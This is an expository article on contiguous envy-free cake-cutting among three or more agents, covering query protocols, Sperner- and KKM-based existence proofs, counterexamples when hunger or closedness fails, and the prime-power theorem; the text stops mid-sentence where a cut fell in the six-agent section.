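# Contiguous envy-free division among three or more agents: existence, impossibility and the role of preference restrictions

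## The problem, and why two agents are easy

Contiguous envy-free division is a problem in fair division, the study of how to share a resource among agents who value its parts differently. The resource lies along a line, like a strip of land beside a road or a day's time on a machine. Each agent must get one unbroken interval, and no agent may prefer another's interval to its own. Researchers call the resource a cake and the problem cake-cutting.

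Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach began the mathematical study of cake-cutting in Poland during the Second World War (Procaccia 2013, *Cake Cutting: Not Just Child's Play*). They wanted each of n agents to get at least 1/n of the cake by its own valuation, which is now called proportionality. The requirement that no agent envy another came later, in a 1958 puzzle book by George Gamow and Marvin Stern. The requirement that each piece be unbroken is practical, because someone with a forty-minute job to run on a shared machine has little use for two separate twenty-minute slots.

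### The model

The cake is the interval [0,1]. To divide it among n agents, we make n−1 cuts and give each agent one of the n resulting intervals, in any order. Two cuts may fall at the same point, which leaves an agent with an empty piece. The agents must share out the whole cake. Without that rule the problem would be trivial, because throwing everything away leaves nobody with anything to envy, as Brânzei and Nisan (2017) point out in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*.

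Each agent i has a valuation $v_i$, a rule that gives a number to every interval. In the standard model the agent has a density $f_i(x) \ge 0$, which measures how much it cares about the cake near x, and the value of an interval is the area under the density:

$$v_i(a,b) = \int_a^b f_i(x)\,dx, \qquad v_i(0,1) = 1.$$

Such a valuation is additive, meaning that the values of separate parts add up. A single point is worth nothing, so it does not matter which neighbour owns the point where a cut falls.

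Additivity rules out some realistic valuations. Suppose that every session on the machine begins with ten minutes of setup. A fifteen-minute slot then gives five useful minutes, while a thirty-minute slot gives twenty, which is four times as much for twice the length. This valuation is not additive, but it is monotone, meaning that enlarging an interval never lowers its value. Much of the theory requires only monotonicity and continuity in the endpoints. Some of it also requires agents to be hungry, which means that they always prefer a piece of positive length to an empty one.

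Write $A_i$ for the piece that goes to agent i. The division is envy-free if

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j) \quad \text{for all agents } i, j,$$

and ε-envy-free if the shortfall $v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)$ is at most ε for every pair of agents. With the whole cake worth 1, an ε of 0.01 means that no agent thinks another's piece better than its own by more than one percent of the cake. Every comparison here uses one agent's own numbers, and nobody ever has to decide whether A's pleasure in a piece exceeds B's.

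For additive valuations, an envy-free division is always proportional, because each agent holds the piece it values most, and the best of n pieces whose values sum to 1 is worth at least 1/n. The converse also holds for two agents, since a piece worth at least half is worth at least as much as the other piece. It fails for three. *Cake Cutting* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), a set of lecture notes from a Harvard course, gives a proportional division in which every agent is envious, because each values its own piece at 1/3 and the next agent's at 2/3.

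A valuation is a function on a continuum, and no agent could recite it in full. The usual assumption is therefore that a referee, who starts out knowing nothing of the agents' tastes, puts questions to them one at a time. Jack Robertson and William Webb described two kinds of question in a 1998 book, and the model carries their names:

- $\mathrm{Eval}_i(a,b)$ asks agent i what the interval [a,b] is worth to it.
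- $\mathrm{Cut}_i(a,t)$ asks agent i for a point b such that [a,b] is worth exactly t to it.

The agents answer honestly with exact real numbers. A protocol's query complexity is the number of queries the referee makes, and the referee's own arithmetic doesn't count. A finite protocol stops after finitely many queries whatever the valuations are, even if nobody can predict the number in advance.

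### Cut and choose

Two agents can divide a cake by a method that parents have long used with their children. One child cuts the cake into two pieces that it values equally, and the other takes the piece it prefers. Procaccia writes this method as two queries. The referee first asks $\mathrm{Cut}_1(0, 1/2)$ and gets a point y, then asks $\mathrm{Eval}_2(0,y)$. If the second answer is at least 1/2, agent 2 takes [0,y] and agent 1 takes [y,1]; otherwise they take the opposite pieces. Agent 1 envies no one because it values both pieces at 1/2, and agent 2 envies no one because it gets a piece it values at least as much as the other.

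For example, suppose agent A values the cake uniformly, with density 1, and agent B prefers the left, with density 3/2 on the left half and 1/2 on the right half. If B cuts, it cuts at 1/3, because 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. A values the left piece at 1/3 and the right piece at 2/3, so A takes the right and B keeps the left. If A cuts instead, it cuts at 1/2, and B takes the left piece, which it values at 3/4. Both divisions are envy-free, although the chooser does better than the cutter in each.

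Any cut between 1/3 and 1/2 is envy-free if B takes the left piece and A the right. In general, for two additive agents, the envy-free cuts run from one agent's halfway point to the other's. One cut query finds either end of this interval exactly, even if the halfway points coincide and only one envy-free cut exists.

The method relies on additivity in both steps. Knowing that the left piece is worth 1/2 tells the referee what the right piece is worth only because the two values must sum to 1. If a valuation is only monotone, there is still a point where the two sides have equal value, but the referee does not know what value to name in a cut query. The referee must instead search for that point, moving the cut to the right if the left side is worth less and to the left otherwise, and halving the step each time. Hollender and Rubinstein (2023), in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*,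 state that finding an ε-envy-free division between two agents with monotone valuations, using only value queries, takes a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε), and that no method can do better. They assume a limit on how fast a value can change as an endpoint moves, because otherwise a tiny error in the cut could change the values greatly. So two agents are easy in the strict sense of an exact answer in two queries only when valuations are additive and the referee may ask for cuts.

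### Three agents, two cuts

With three agents, A can cut the cake into three pieces of equal value and let the others choose. This works if the others want different pieces. Suppose instead that the others are B and B's twin, who has the same density. A cuts at 1/3 and 2/3. B and the twin both value the pieces, from left to right, at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so both want the left one.

The natural repair is to shrink the left piece until B and the twin value the first two pieces equally. That puts the first cut at 5/18, where each of those pieces is worth 5/12 to them. Because pieces must be unbroken, the sliver between 5/18 and 1/3 can only join the middle piece. A, who was going to take the right third, now values the middle piece at 7/18, which is 1/18 more than the right third. The referee can shift the second cut to the left until A is satisfied, but this shrinks the middle piece, so B and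 the twin no longer value the first two pieces equally and the first cut has to move again.

Each adjustment takes two queries. The first asks an agent how much a stretch of cake is worth to them, and the second asks the same agent to halve it. A full round of adjustments reduces A's envy from 1/18 to 1/216, and every further round divides it by 12. The cuts converge to 3/11 and 7/11, where no agent envies another, but never reach them. A referee who knew the densities could find these points by solving two linear equations, but a referee who can only ask queries doesn't have the information to write those equations down.

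These three agents are not a hard case, since cuts at 1/4 and 1/2 also satisfy everyone, and a different sequence of questions finds those cuts. But the example shows the general difficulty. With two agents there is only one cut, and one agent can place it alone. With three, the middle piece touches both cuts, so whether one cut is right depends on where the other is, and different agents care about the two cuts.

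### An easy case for three

Now replace B's twin with an agent C who is B's mirror image, with density 1/2 on the left half and 3/2 on the right. Give B the piece [0,x], A the piece [x,1−x] and C the piece [1−x,1], for some x below 1/2. The middle piece is symmetric about the centre of the cake, so B's high density on one side of it and low density on the other average out to 1, and C's do the same. The values are:

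| Agent | [0,x] | [x,1−x] | [1−x,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 1−2x | x |
| B | 3x/2 | 1−2x | x/2 |
| C | x/2 | 1−2x | 3x/2 |

A is content with the middle if 1−2x ≥ x, which means x ≤ 1/3. B is content with the left if 3x/2 ≥ 1−2x, which means x ≥ 2/7, and B never wants the right piece. C's condition is the same as B's, so every x from 2/7 to 1/3 gives an envy-free division. At x = 0.3, A values its own piece at 0.40 and each of the others at 0.30, while B and C each value their own piece at 0.45 and the others at 0.40 and 0.15.

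At that point all three agents strictly prefer what they have, so the cuts can also move a little independently of each other without making anyone envious. On a plot of the first cut against the second, the envy-free pairs fill a small four-sided region with corners at (2/7, 5/7), (3/11, 7/11), (1/3, 2/3) and (4/11, 8/11). The region takes up a little under one percent of all possible pairs of cuts. Because it has some width, a referee can land in it without knowing where it is, for example by trying x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in turn.

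There is also a quicker way, which finds an exact envy-free division in four queries. A marks thirds with two cut queries, and the referee asks B for the value of [0,1/3] and C for the value of [2/3,1]. Both answer 1/2. The rest of the cake is then worth only 1/2 to each of them, so neither can prefer another piece to their own.

Hard instances have no such region. Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols*, constructs sets of three agents for whom exactly one pair of cuts gives an envy-free division. These agents' densities stay between about 0.71 and 1.41 over the whole cake, so they are closer to valuing it uniformly than B and C are. Stromquist compares the referee to someone who must guess an arbitrary real number and is told only whether each guess is too high or too low.

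### Three questions

People often conflate three questions with different answers when they sum up this subject by saying that contiguous envy-free division is impossible for three or more agents without mild constraints.

An envy-free contiguous division exists for any number of agents under mild conditions on their preferences. Su (1999), in *Rental Harmony*, assumes only that agents are hungry and that their preferences are closed, meaning that a piece that is a favourite throughout a convergent sequence of divisions is still a favourite at the limit. Preferences need not be additive.

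Two queries are enough to find an exact contiguous envy-free division between two additive agents. For three or more agents, Stromquist proved that no finite protocol finds an exact one for every set of valuations.

The conditions that settle existence do not settle this second question. Stromquist's agents are hungry and their valuations are continuous, so they meet Su's conditions in full. An envy-free division is certain to exist for them, and there is still no finite protocol that is certain to find it. Su's proof itself gives some idea of how both things can be true: it builds a sequence of ever better approximations and takes the limit, and a procedure that has to stop will stop short of the limit. (On its own this does not rule out some cleverer method. After all, cut and choose hits its target exactly. Ruling out every method takes a separate argument.)

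Brânzei and Nisan observe that the impossibility result leaves open how many queries a close approximation takes. They show that for additive agents, a method close to brute force always works, in which every agent cuts the cake into many cells of small equal value and the protocol looks for a good division among the cell boundaries. The number of queries is then proportional to n/ε. If ε is one millionth, that is millions of queries, whereas the base-2 logarithm of 1/ε is only about 20. Researchers therefore call a protocol efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of log(1/ε).

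Whether an efficient protocol exists depends on the number of agents. The five-agent case was open until November 2026, when Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues (*Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents*, 2026) and Mackenzie and Suzuki (*Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, 2026) gave efficient protocols for it. Mackenzie and Suzuki also proved that no efficient protocol exists for seven or more agents, even when every valuation is additive. The six-agent case is still open.

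## Why a contiguous envy-free division exists

Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall proved independently in 1980 that a contiguous envy-free division exists for any number of agents. Both assumed additive valuations (Meunier and Zerbib, 2018, *Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces*). Stromquist used a fixed-point theorem, and Gale (1993) remarked in a magazine column on cake-cutting that this proof does not indicate how to find the division.

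After reading Stromquist's article, Forest Simmons found a more direct argument based on Emanuel Sperner's 1928 lemma about labelled triangles. Simmons never published it, but Su did in 1999. Su's version assumes that every agent, shown any set of cuts, can name at least one favourite piece, that the agents are hungry, and that their preferences are closed. Under these assumptions, some set of cuts lets each agent have a different piece that is among its favourites.

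### The triangle of cuts

For three agents, we can describe a pair of cuts by the lengths of the three pieces, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The lengths are never negative and they sum to 1, so the possible triples form a triangle. At each corner one piece is the whole cake, and along each side one piece is empty. (For four agents the possible lengths form a tetrahedron, and for n agents its analogue in n−1 dimensions, which mathematicians call a simplex.)

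Simmons divides this triangle into many small triangles and gives every grid point an owner, so that each small triangle has one corner owned by A, one by B and one by C. On a grid where all lengths are multiples of 1/N, the owner of the point with lengths i/N, j/N and k/N can be chosen by the remainder when j + 2k is divided by 3. B owns the points with remainder 0, A those with remainder 1 and C those with remainder 2. A step to a neighbouring point always changes the remainder, and the corners of a small triangle are all neighbours, so they have three different owners.

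The referee then asks the owner of each point which piece it would choose with those cuts, and labels the point 1, 2 or 3 for the left, middle or right piece. An owner with several favourites names any one of them.

This example uses the three agents from the easy case earlier. A values the cake uniformly, B has density 3/2 on the left half and 1/2 on the right, and C's density is the mirror image of B's. If the piece lengths are multiples of 1/4, there are fifteen points. In the picture, the letter at each point shows its owner and the number shows the owner's answer.

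```
                B1
             A1    C1
          C2    B1    A1
       B2    A2    C3    B3
    A2    C2    B2    A3    C3
```

At the top corner, the first piece is the whole cake. At the bottom left the second piece is the whole cake, and at the bottom right the third piece is. The entry C2 at the left end of the third row is for pieces of lengths 1/2, 1/2 and 0. C values the left half at 1/4 and the right half at 3/4, so C names the second piece. At the right end of that row the lengths are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. A values both halves equally and happens to name the first piece.

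Hunger restricts the labels on the boundary. At the top corner two of the pieces are empty, so the owner answers 1, whichever agent that is. Along the left side the third piece is empty, so nobody answers 3 there. Likewise, nobody answers 2 on the right side or 1 along the bottom. In the interior the answers can be anything. A labelling with this boundary pattern is a Sperner labelling.

### Sperner's lemma

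Sperner proved that every such labelling contains an odd number of small triangles with all three labels, so there is at least one. The following proof, which Su traces to work by Cohen and Kuhn in the late 1960s, also gives a way to find one.

The large triangle is like a house, and the small triangles are its rooms. An edge is a door if one end has label 1 and the other has label 2. A room with labels 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one door, a room with labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other room has none.

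Outside doors can only be on the left side of the house, because each of the other sides lacks label 1 or label 2. Along the left side, the labels start at 1 and end at 2, so they switch an odd number of times. Each switch is a door, so the number of outside doors is odd.

Now enter through an outside door. If the room has all three labels, stop. Otherwise it has a second door, so go through that one, and carry on in the same way. The walk can never come back to a room it has already passed through, because that room would need a third door. As there are finitely many rooms, the walk ends either in a room with all three labels or back outside, through another outside door. Walks that end outside use up the outside doors in pairs. The number of outside doors is odd, so at least one of them leads to a room with all three labels. (Any such rooms that cannot be reached from outside are joined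 to each other in pairs by walks of their own, which is why the total is odd.)

In the picture, the referee starts at the top corner and goes down the left side, hearing the answers 1, 1 and 2. The outside door is the edge between A1 and C2. It leads to a room whose third corner is B1, so the next door is the edge between C2 and B1. That door leads to a room whose third corner is A2, and the next door is the edge between B1 and A2. The walk ends in the room behind it, which has corners B1, A2 and C3. The referee has questioned the owners of six of the fifteen points.

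With four agents, the rooms are small tetrahedra, and a door is a triangular face with labels 1, 2 and 3. All the outside doors lie on one face of the house. That face is a triangle with a Sperner labelling, so it contains an odd number of doors by the result just proved, and the same walking argument applies. Each additional agent adds one dimension and requires repeating the argument once more.

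Su uses a different grid for more than three agents, because the triangular one does not generalise easily. In a triangle, the new grid connects the centre to each corner and to the midpoint of each side. This makes six small triangles, each with one old corner, one midpoint and the centre as its corners. A can own the old corners, B the midpoints and C the centre. A tetrahedron also has face centres, which a fourth agent can own. Repeating the subdivision makes the grid as fine as desired.

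### From nearby cuts to a single set of cuts

The corners of a small triangle with all three labels represent three slightly different pairs of cuts, and at each corner a different agent chooses a different piece. In the picture, B chooses the left piece when the cuts are at 1/2 and 3/4, A chooses the middle when they are at 1/4 and 3/4, and C chooses the right when they are at 1/4 and 1/2. The centre of the triangle has cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, where this assignment is exactly envy-free.

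That outcome is luck, because if we swap the owners A and B throughout the picture, the walk ends in the same room but with A choosing the left piece and B the middle. No cuts make that assignment envy-free, since A would be content with the left piece only if it were at least as long as either of the others, and B, who likes the left side of the cake better, would then want it too.

The proof eliminates such false matches by repeatedly refining the grid. Each grid contains a small triangle with all three labels. These triangles shrink as the grid is refined, and because the large triangle is closed and bounded, some sequence of them converges to a single point. There are only six ways to match three agents to three pieces, so at least one matching occurs infinitely often along the sequence. Suppose that matching gives B the left piece, A the middle and C the right. Then B chose the left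 piece at cuts that converge to the limit, and since B's preferences are closed, the left piece is also among B's favourites at the limit. The same holds for A with the middle piece and C with the right. These favourites all refer to the same cuts, so the division is envy-free.

An agent with a continuous valuation has closed preferences, because an inequality such as $v(\text{left}) \ge v(\text{middle})$ still holds in the limit. Closedness excludes value concentrated at a single point, such as an indivisible cherry that everyone at the table wants, the example in Gale's column.

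### What the proof does not need

The referee asks agents only which piece they would choose from a given set. The argument uses only their answers, so it doesn't need numerical values, additivity or monotonicity. An agent may prefer a short piece to a longer one that contains it, provided that the agent never chooses an empty piece. Agents may use "arbitrary complicated logic or no logic at all", as Avvakumov and Karasev put it in *Envy-free division using mapping degree* (2019).

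An agent's choice may also depend on how the rest of the cake is cut. Someone buying a plot of land beside a road might want the middle plot only if the plots on both sides are large, so that no neighbour is too close. Su's theorem covers this buyer, because agents know all the cuts when they choose a piece. It does not cover a buyer who cares who gets the neighbouring plots, because the referee asks agents to choose before any pieces are assigned.

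Hunger is a slightly stronger assumption than the labelling requires. A user of the earlier machine, which takes ten minutes to set up, is not hungry, because they are indifferent between a five-minute slot and no slot at all. But an agent with a monotone valuation always has a non-empty piece among their favourites, so the referee can tell owners to name a non-empty piece whenever there is a tie. The boundary labels then come out as before.

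Other proofs do use hunger in its strict form, and for these Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe a repair that works for every monotone valuation. They replace v by a mixture of v and plain length,

$$v'(a,b) = (1-\gamma)\,v(a,b) + \gamma\,(b-a),$$

where γ is a small positive number. Every extra bit of cake now has some value, so the agent is hungry. The change alters the value of any interval by at most γ, so a division that is envy-free under v′ is 2γ-envy-free under v. This can be done for every γ, however small, and Hollender and Rubinstein supply the last step: if ε-envy-free divisions exist for every positive ε, a limit argument like the one above shows that an exact one exists too.

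### How close, and how long a walk

A referee who stops at a particular grid can choose any corner of the small triangle the walk has found as an approximate division. Su stresses that the approximation is in the physical size of the pieces. For each agent, some shift of the cuts by no more than the width of the grid would make its assigned piece a favourite, but that alone does not limit how much the agent envies another. If half of the cake's value to an agent lies in a strip of width 0.001, moving a cut by 0.001 can remove that half from the agent's piece.

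To bound the envy, the referee needs to know how fast values can change as the cuts move. Suppose that moving the endpoints of an interval changes its value by at most L times the total distance moved. For an additive agent, L can be the maximum value density. On a grid of width 1/N, each cut differs by at most 1/N between the corners of a small triangle, so the value of any piece differs by at most 2L/N. Compared with the corner where an agent named a piece as their favorite, that piece may be worth up to 2L/N less at the chosen corner, and another piece may be worth up to 2L/N more. The envy is therefore at most 4L/N.

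For A, B and C, whose densities never exceed 3/2, an ε of 0.01 requires N = 600, which gives a grid of 360,000 small triangles. With four agents and the same N, the grid would have 216 million small tetrahedra, and each further agent would multiply the number by 600.

Those figures are ceilings, and Su points out that the walk can end much sooner, since the referee questions only the owners of points beside the path. But nothing in the argument keeps the path short. It may wind through a large share of the rooms before it reaches one with all three labels, which is why Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues say that the classical existence proofs do not yield efficient algorithms. (Complexity theorists call the class of search problems that such path-following solves PPAD.)

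### Gale's route

David Gale found another way to prove the theorem in the early 1980s, while working on a problem about markets. As Musin (2015) explains in *KKM type theorems with boundary conditions*, Gale wanted to show that prices can balance a market in which people trade indivisible goods for money. His key step was a result he called the "red, white and blue lemma". If three people each paint a triangle in three colours, following certain rules at the boundary, then some point is red for one person, white for another and blue for the third. The lemma proves the cake theorem if each point represents a way to cut the cake into three contiguous pieces and each person's colour at that point shows which piece they prefer. At the point where the three colours differ, each person prefers a different piece, so the cake can be divided without envy.

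Gale has no owners and no grid. Avvakumov and Karasev write the proof out in full, and it runs as follows.

The proof first turns each agent's preferences into weights. For every set of cuts x, agent j spreads a total weight of 1 over the n pieces. The weight on piece i, $f_{ij}(x)$, varies continuously with x. A piece gets positive weight only if it is among the agent's favourites at x or at cuts very close to x. An empty piece gets no weight because the agents are hungry.

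Next, average over the agents:

$$h_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{ij}(x).$$

The averages $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are never negative and sum to 1, so they are the coordinates of a point in the simplex. This gives a continuous map from the simplex to itself. If piece i is empty at x, then $h_i(x) = 0$, so the map sends every side of the simplex into itself.

Such a map must reach every point of the simplex. This is a form of a theorem that Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz published in 1929 (Bronisław Knaster also helped to found cake-cutting). In a triangle, as x goes once round the boundary, its image also goes once round the boundary, apart from some possible backtracking. If the path of x then shrinks to a single point inside the triangle, its image shrinks to a single point too. The image starts as a loop around the centre, so it must cross the centre as it shrinks. McGinnis and Zerbib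 (2024) note in *Using the KKM theorem* that this theorem, Sperner's lemma and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem are equivalent, in the sense that each follows easily from either of the others. So Gale's proof and Simmons's draw on the same fact about the simplex.

In particular, there are cuts x at which every average equals 1/n. Each piece then attracts a total weight of exactly 1, and each agent has handed out a total weight of exactly 1. For three agents the weights might look like this:

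| Agent | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every row and column of the table sums to 1. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann showed that any such table is a weighted average of assignments that each give every agent one piece. In this table, the order B, A, C from left to right has weight 0.6, and the orders B, C, A and A, B, C each have weight 0.2. Every assignment in such an average gives each agent a piece on which that agent has put positive weight, as the proof requires.

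Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, leads to the same conclusion. Any k agents assign a total weight of k, and each piece receives at most 1, so these agents assign positive weight to at least k pieces. By Hall's theorem, each agent can then get a different piece, one to which it assigned positive weight.

So far, the pieces are favourites only at x or at cuts close to it. If we require the cuts to be closer and closer to x and take the limit, the pieces are favourites at the limiting cuts themselves, again because preferences are closed.

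Both routes depend on topology in n−1 dimensions. For up to five agents, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues instead prove existence using nothing stronger than the intermediate value theorem, the fact that a continuous quantity must pass through zero to go from negative to positive.

### More than bare existence

When valuations are monotone, no other contiguous division makes every agent strictly better off than a contiguous envy-free one, as Gale's column proves. If the two divisions have different cuts, some piece I of the envy-free division strictly contains some piece J of the other. The agent who gets J values J no more than I, and values I no more than its own piece in the envy-free division, so it does not gain. If the cuts are the same, no agent can gain from a different assignment, because each already had a favourite piece.

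Woodall also proved a stronger theorem. Even if one agent keeps its preferences secret, the cake can be cut so that, whichever piece that agent takes, the others can share out the remaining pieces without envy. Asada, Frick and colleagues rediscovered this result in *Fair division and generalizations of Sperner- and KKM-type results* (2017) by strengthening Gale's lemma. Their example is a birthday cake that the other guests cut in advance so that the birthday girl can pick first.

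Gale's averaging proves the stronger theorem if we average over only the n−1 agents whose preferences are known. At the centre of the simplex, each piece then receives a total weight of (n−1)/n, which is less than 1. Any k of these agents assign a total weight of k, so they must spread it over more than k pieces. If we remove any one piece, at least k of those pieces are left, so Hall's condition still holds.

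It follows that hungry agents with closed preferences always have at least two envy-free divisions, counting different assignments of the same pieces as different divisions, as Jojić, Panina and Živaljević (2025) show in *Lower bounds on the number of envy-free divisions*. Suppose that only one set of cuts works. If agent 1 is the secretive one, every other agent must have at least two favourite pieces at those cuts, because agent 1 could take a sole favourite. If agent 2 is secretive instead, agent 2 can take either of two favourites, and in both cases the others can divide up the rest without envy, which gives two divisions.

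Two is also the largest number of envy-free divisions that can be guaranteed, because Jojić and colleagues construct preferences for every number of agents that allow exactly two, both with the same cuts. Stromquist's hard instances for three agents are examples, since only one pair of cuts works and the pieces can then be assigned in two ways.

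## What goes wrong when the existence conditions are dropped

Su's theorem assumes that preferences are closed and that agents are hungry. An envy-free division may not exist, even for two agents, if preferences are not closed. If agents are not hungry, whether a division is guaranteed to exist depends on how they treat empty pieces and on whether the number of agents is a prime power.

### A cherry on the cake

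Suppose that two hungry agents each put 90 percent of the cake's value on a cherry at the midpoint and spread the other 10 percent evenly. Wherever the cut falls, both want the piece with the cherry. This holds even for a cut at exactly 1/2, because the cherry still has to go with one of the pieces. The agent who misses the cherry values their own piece at most at 0.1 and the other piece at least at 0.9, so not even an approximately envy-free division exists for any ε below 0.8.

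As the cut approaches 1/2 from the left, the right piece remains the favourite, so if the preferences were closed, it would also be a favourite at 1/2. By the same argument, the left piece would be a favourite at 1/2 too, because it remains the favourite when the cut approaches from the right. But only one piece can contain the cherry, so the preferences are not closed.

### Items in a row

A row of indivisible items, such as fixed time slots or plots of land with existing boundaries, is a cake that can be cut only between items. Each agent must get an unbroken block. Exact envy-freeness is impossible even with one item and two agents who want it. The usual substitute is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which Eric Budish introduced in 2011. It allows an agent to envy another's block only if removing one item from that block would eliminate the envy.

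For contiguous blocks, a stricter version requires the removed item to come from an end, so that what remains is still a block. Suppose two agents both value four items at 1, 9, 1 and 2, in that order. If one agent gets the first three items, worth 11, the other gets only 2. Removing the 9 would eliminate the envy but leave a gap, and removing either end item leaves 10, so this division fails the stricter test. If each agent gets two items, the blocks are worth 10 and 3. This division passes because the 9 is at the end of its block, and removing it leaves only 1.

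Igarashi (2022), in *How to cut a discrete cake fairly*, proved that a contiguous division of this stricter kind exists for any number of agents with monotone valuations. A simpler method is to spread each item over a unit of cake, take an envy-free division of the cake and move each cut to a gap between items. This gives a weaker guarantee, because moving the cuts can shrink one agent's block while enlarging another's. For additive agents, it limits the envy only to twice the value of the most valuable item.

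Bilò and colleagues (2018), in *Almost Envy-Free Allocations with Connected Bundles*, returned to Sperner's lemma instead. Their knives move along the row in half-steps, so each knife is either between two items or on top of one, which it hides. The lemma gives a group of very similar divisions at which different agents want different blocks. The hidden items must then be handed out, which they managed for up to four agents. For more agents, they could guarantee only that removing two items would eliminate any envy.

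The obstacle was that their agents treated the two ends of a block alike, so agents who wanted neighbouring blocks could conflict over the item between them. Igarashi instead made each agent pessimistic about getting the item at the left end of a block and optimistic about getting the item at the right end, and made the rounding favour whoever wants the block on the left.

Chores need a separate proof. When every item is a burden, such as a night shift, an agent envies others because its own block is too heavy, so EF1 removes an item from the envious agent's own block. *Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting* (Sun and Li, 2026) proved existence for any number of agents, assuming only that adding a chore never makes a block lighter. In the proof, an agent's estimate of a block also depends on the item just outside the block's left end. *Approximately Envy-free and Equitable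 Allocations of Indivisible Items for Non-monotone Valuations* (Bilò, Loebl and Vinci, 2025) had independently proved the same result as a special case of a theorem about valuations that need not be monotone.

A strong enough restriction on preferences restores exact envy-freeness. Igarashi cites a 2014 result by Javier Marenco and Tomás Tetzlaff that a contiguous envy-free division exists if exactly one agent likes each item.

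### Agents who would rather have nothing

Hunger can also fail while closedness holds. Segal-Halevi (2017), in *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven*, gives the example of an estate whose heirs must pay tax on the land, so a plot can have negative value for one heir and positive value for another. Giving the good parts to those who like them and then sharing out the bad parts would make the pieces non-contiguous.

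The agents must still divide the whole cake among themselves, so an agent can choose an empty piece only if the cuts leave one. When all n pieces have positive length, each agent must choose one of them, however bad it is. Meunier and Zerbib point out that this last rule is essential. If the cake is poisoned and every agent insists on an empty piece whatever the cuts, no complete division can satisfy them all.

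If every part of the cake is good to everyone, or every part is bad to everyone, an envy-free division exists for any number of agents. Existence is harder to prove when some parts are good and others bad, or when agents disagree about which are good. At a corner of the triangle of cuts, one piece is the whole cake and the others are empty, so an agent who likes the cake chooses the whole, while an agent who dislikes it chooses an empty piece. All three labels can appear along the sides, so the labels need not follow the boundary pattern that Sperner's lemma requires.

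### Making empty pieces alike

If the hunger condition is dropped, another condition must replace it to guarantee an envy-free division. *Envy-free division via configuration spaces* (Panina and Živaljević, 2021) illustrates this with a baguette whose eaters all want an end slice (*gorbushka* in Russian). Three such people can't all be satisfied if they insist on the first or last piece even when it is empty, because a baguette has only two ends.

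A modest remedy is to assume that an agent who is happy with one empty piece is equally happy with any other empty piece left by the same cuts. The baguette then has an envy-free division, though a trivial one. If both cuts are at the left end, the first two pieces are empty and the last is the whole loaf. One person takes the loaf, which is an end piece, and the other two take the empty pieces. The first empty piece is also an end piece, so the assumption makes the second just as good.

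Even when preferences are closed, requiring agents to treat all empty pieces in a division alike does not guarantee an envy-free division in general, as a triangle example by Avvakumov and Karasev shows. Three identical agents always want the first piece, even if it is empty. If the first piece and another are both empty, they like both equally. These preferences meet both conditions. But the agents never like all three pieces at once, because at most two can be empty and they reject any non-empty piece other than the first. Since the agents have the same preferences, an envy-free division would require them to like all three pieces, so none exists.

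These agents are inconsistent in a way that suggests a better remedy. Suppose the cake is cut only once, at 0.4. We can describe this as a division into three pieces in three ways, with the empty piece first, second or third. The agents choose the empty piece in the first description and the interval [0,0.4] in the other two, although the pieces are the same each time.

Segal-Halevi therefore requires an agent to make the same choice whenever the non-empty pieces are the same and, if it chooses an empty piece, to accept any empty piece. We call such an agent consistent. An agent whose valuation gives every empty piece the value zero is automatically consistent, so the requirement doesn't restrict agents who simply compare values.

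Segal-Halevi proved that three consistent agents with closed preferences always have an envy-free division, and conjectured the same for every number of agents. Meunier and Zerbib extended the theorem to four agents and to every prime number of agents. Avvakumov and Karasev then settled the question by proving that an envy-free division always exists when the number of agents is a prime power. They also showed that for every other number, the smallest of which is six, some preferences allow no envy-free division.

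### Counting turns

Gale's map h of averaged weights gives an envy-free division whenever it reaches the centre of the simplex. For hungry agents, h(x) goes around the centre once as x goes around the boundary. Without hunger, h(x) may follow a different path, but h still reaches the centre if that path goes around it a nonzero number of times.

For three agents, consistency fixes this number closely enough. At the corner where the first piece is the whole cake, the whole gets some weight a and the two empty pieces get equal weights b, so h is at (a, b, b). At the next corner h is at (b, a, b). (If a = b, then h is already at the centre.) Seen from the centre, these two points are a third of a turn apart, so along this side h makes a third of a turn plus some whole number k of extra turns. The other two sides of the triangle represent the same physical divisions, with one cut and one empty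 piece, so consistent agents produce the same amount of turning on each. The total is

$$3\left(k + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 3k + 1,$$

which is never zero.

With more agents, the boundary is a sphere of higher dimension, and the mapping degree is the number of times its image wraps round the centre. To find the possible degrees, Avvakumov and Karasev start with the identity map, which has degree 1, and gradually deform it into h while keeping it consistent. The degree can change only when the image of some boundary point passes through the centre. Such a boundary point represents a division with m non-empty pieces, where m is less than n. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ ways to place these m pieces among n positions without changing their order, so the same division appears at $\binom{n}{m}$ boundary points. Because the map stays consistent, the images of all these points pass through the centre at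 the same time.

| Agents | Boundary points per division, for m = 1, 2, …, n−1 | Largest common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 10, 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8 | 2 |

If n is a power of a prime p, every number in its row is a multiple of p. The degree starts at 1 and changes only by multiples of p, so it never reaches zero. The full proof takes more work because consistency matches only parts of the neighbourhoods of these boundary points, but Avvakumov and Karasev show that the total change is still a multiple of p. *Splitting necklaces, with constraints* (Jojić, Panina and Živaljević, 2019) derives the same theorem from results about dividing a stolen necklace among thieves.

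### Six agents with no envy-free division

If n is not a power of a prime, the numbers in its row have no common factor, and some combination of them cancels the initial 1. For six agents,

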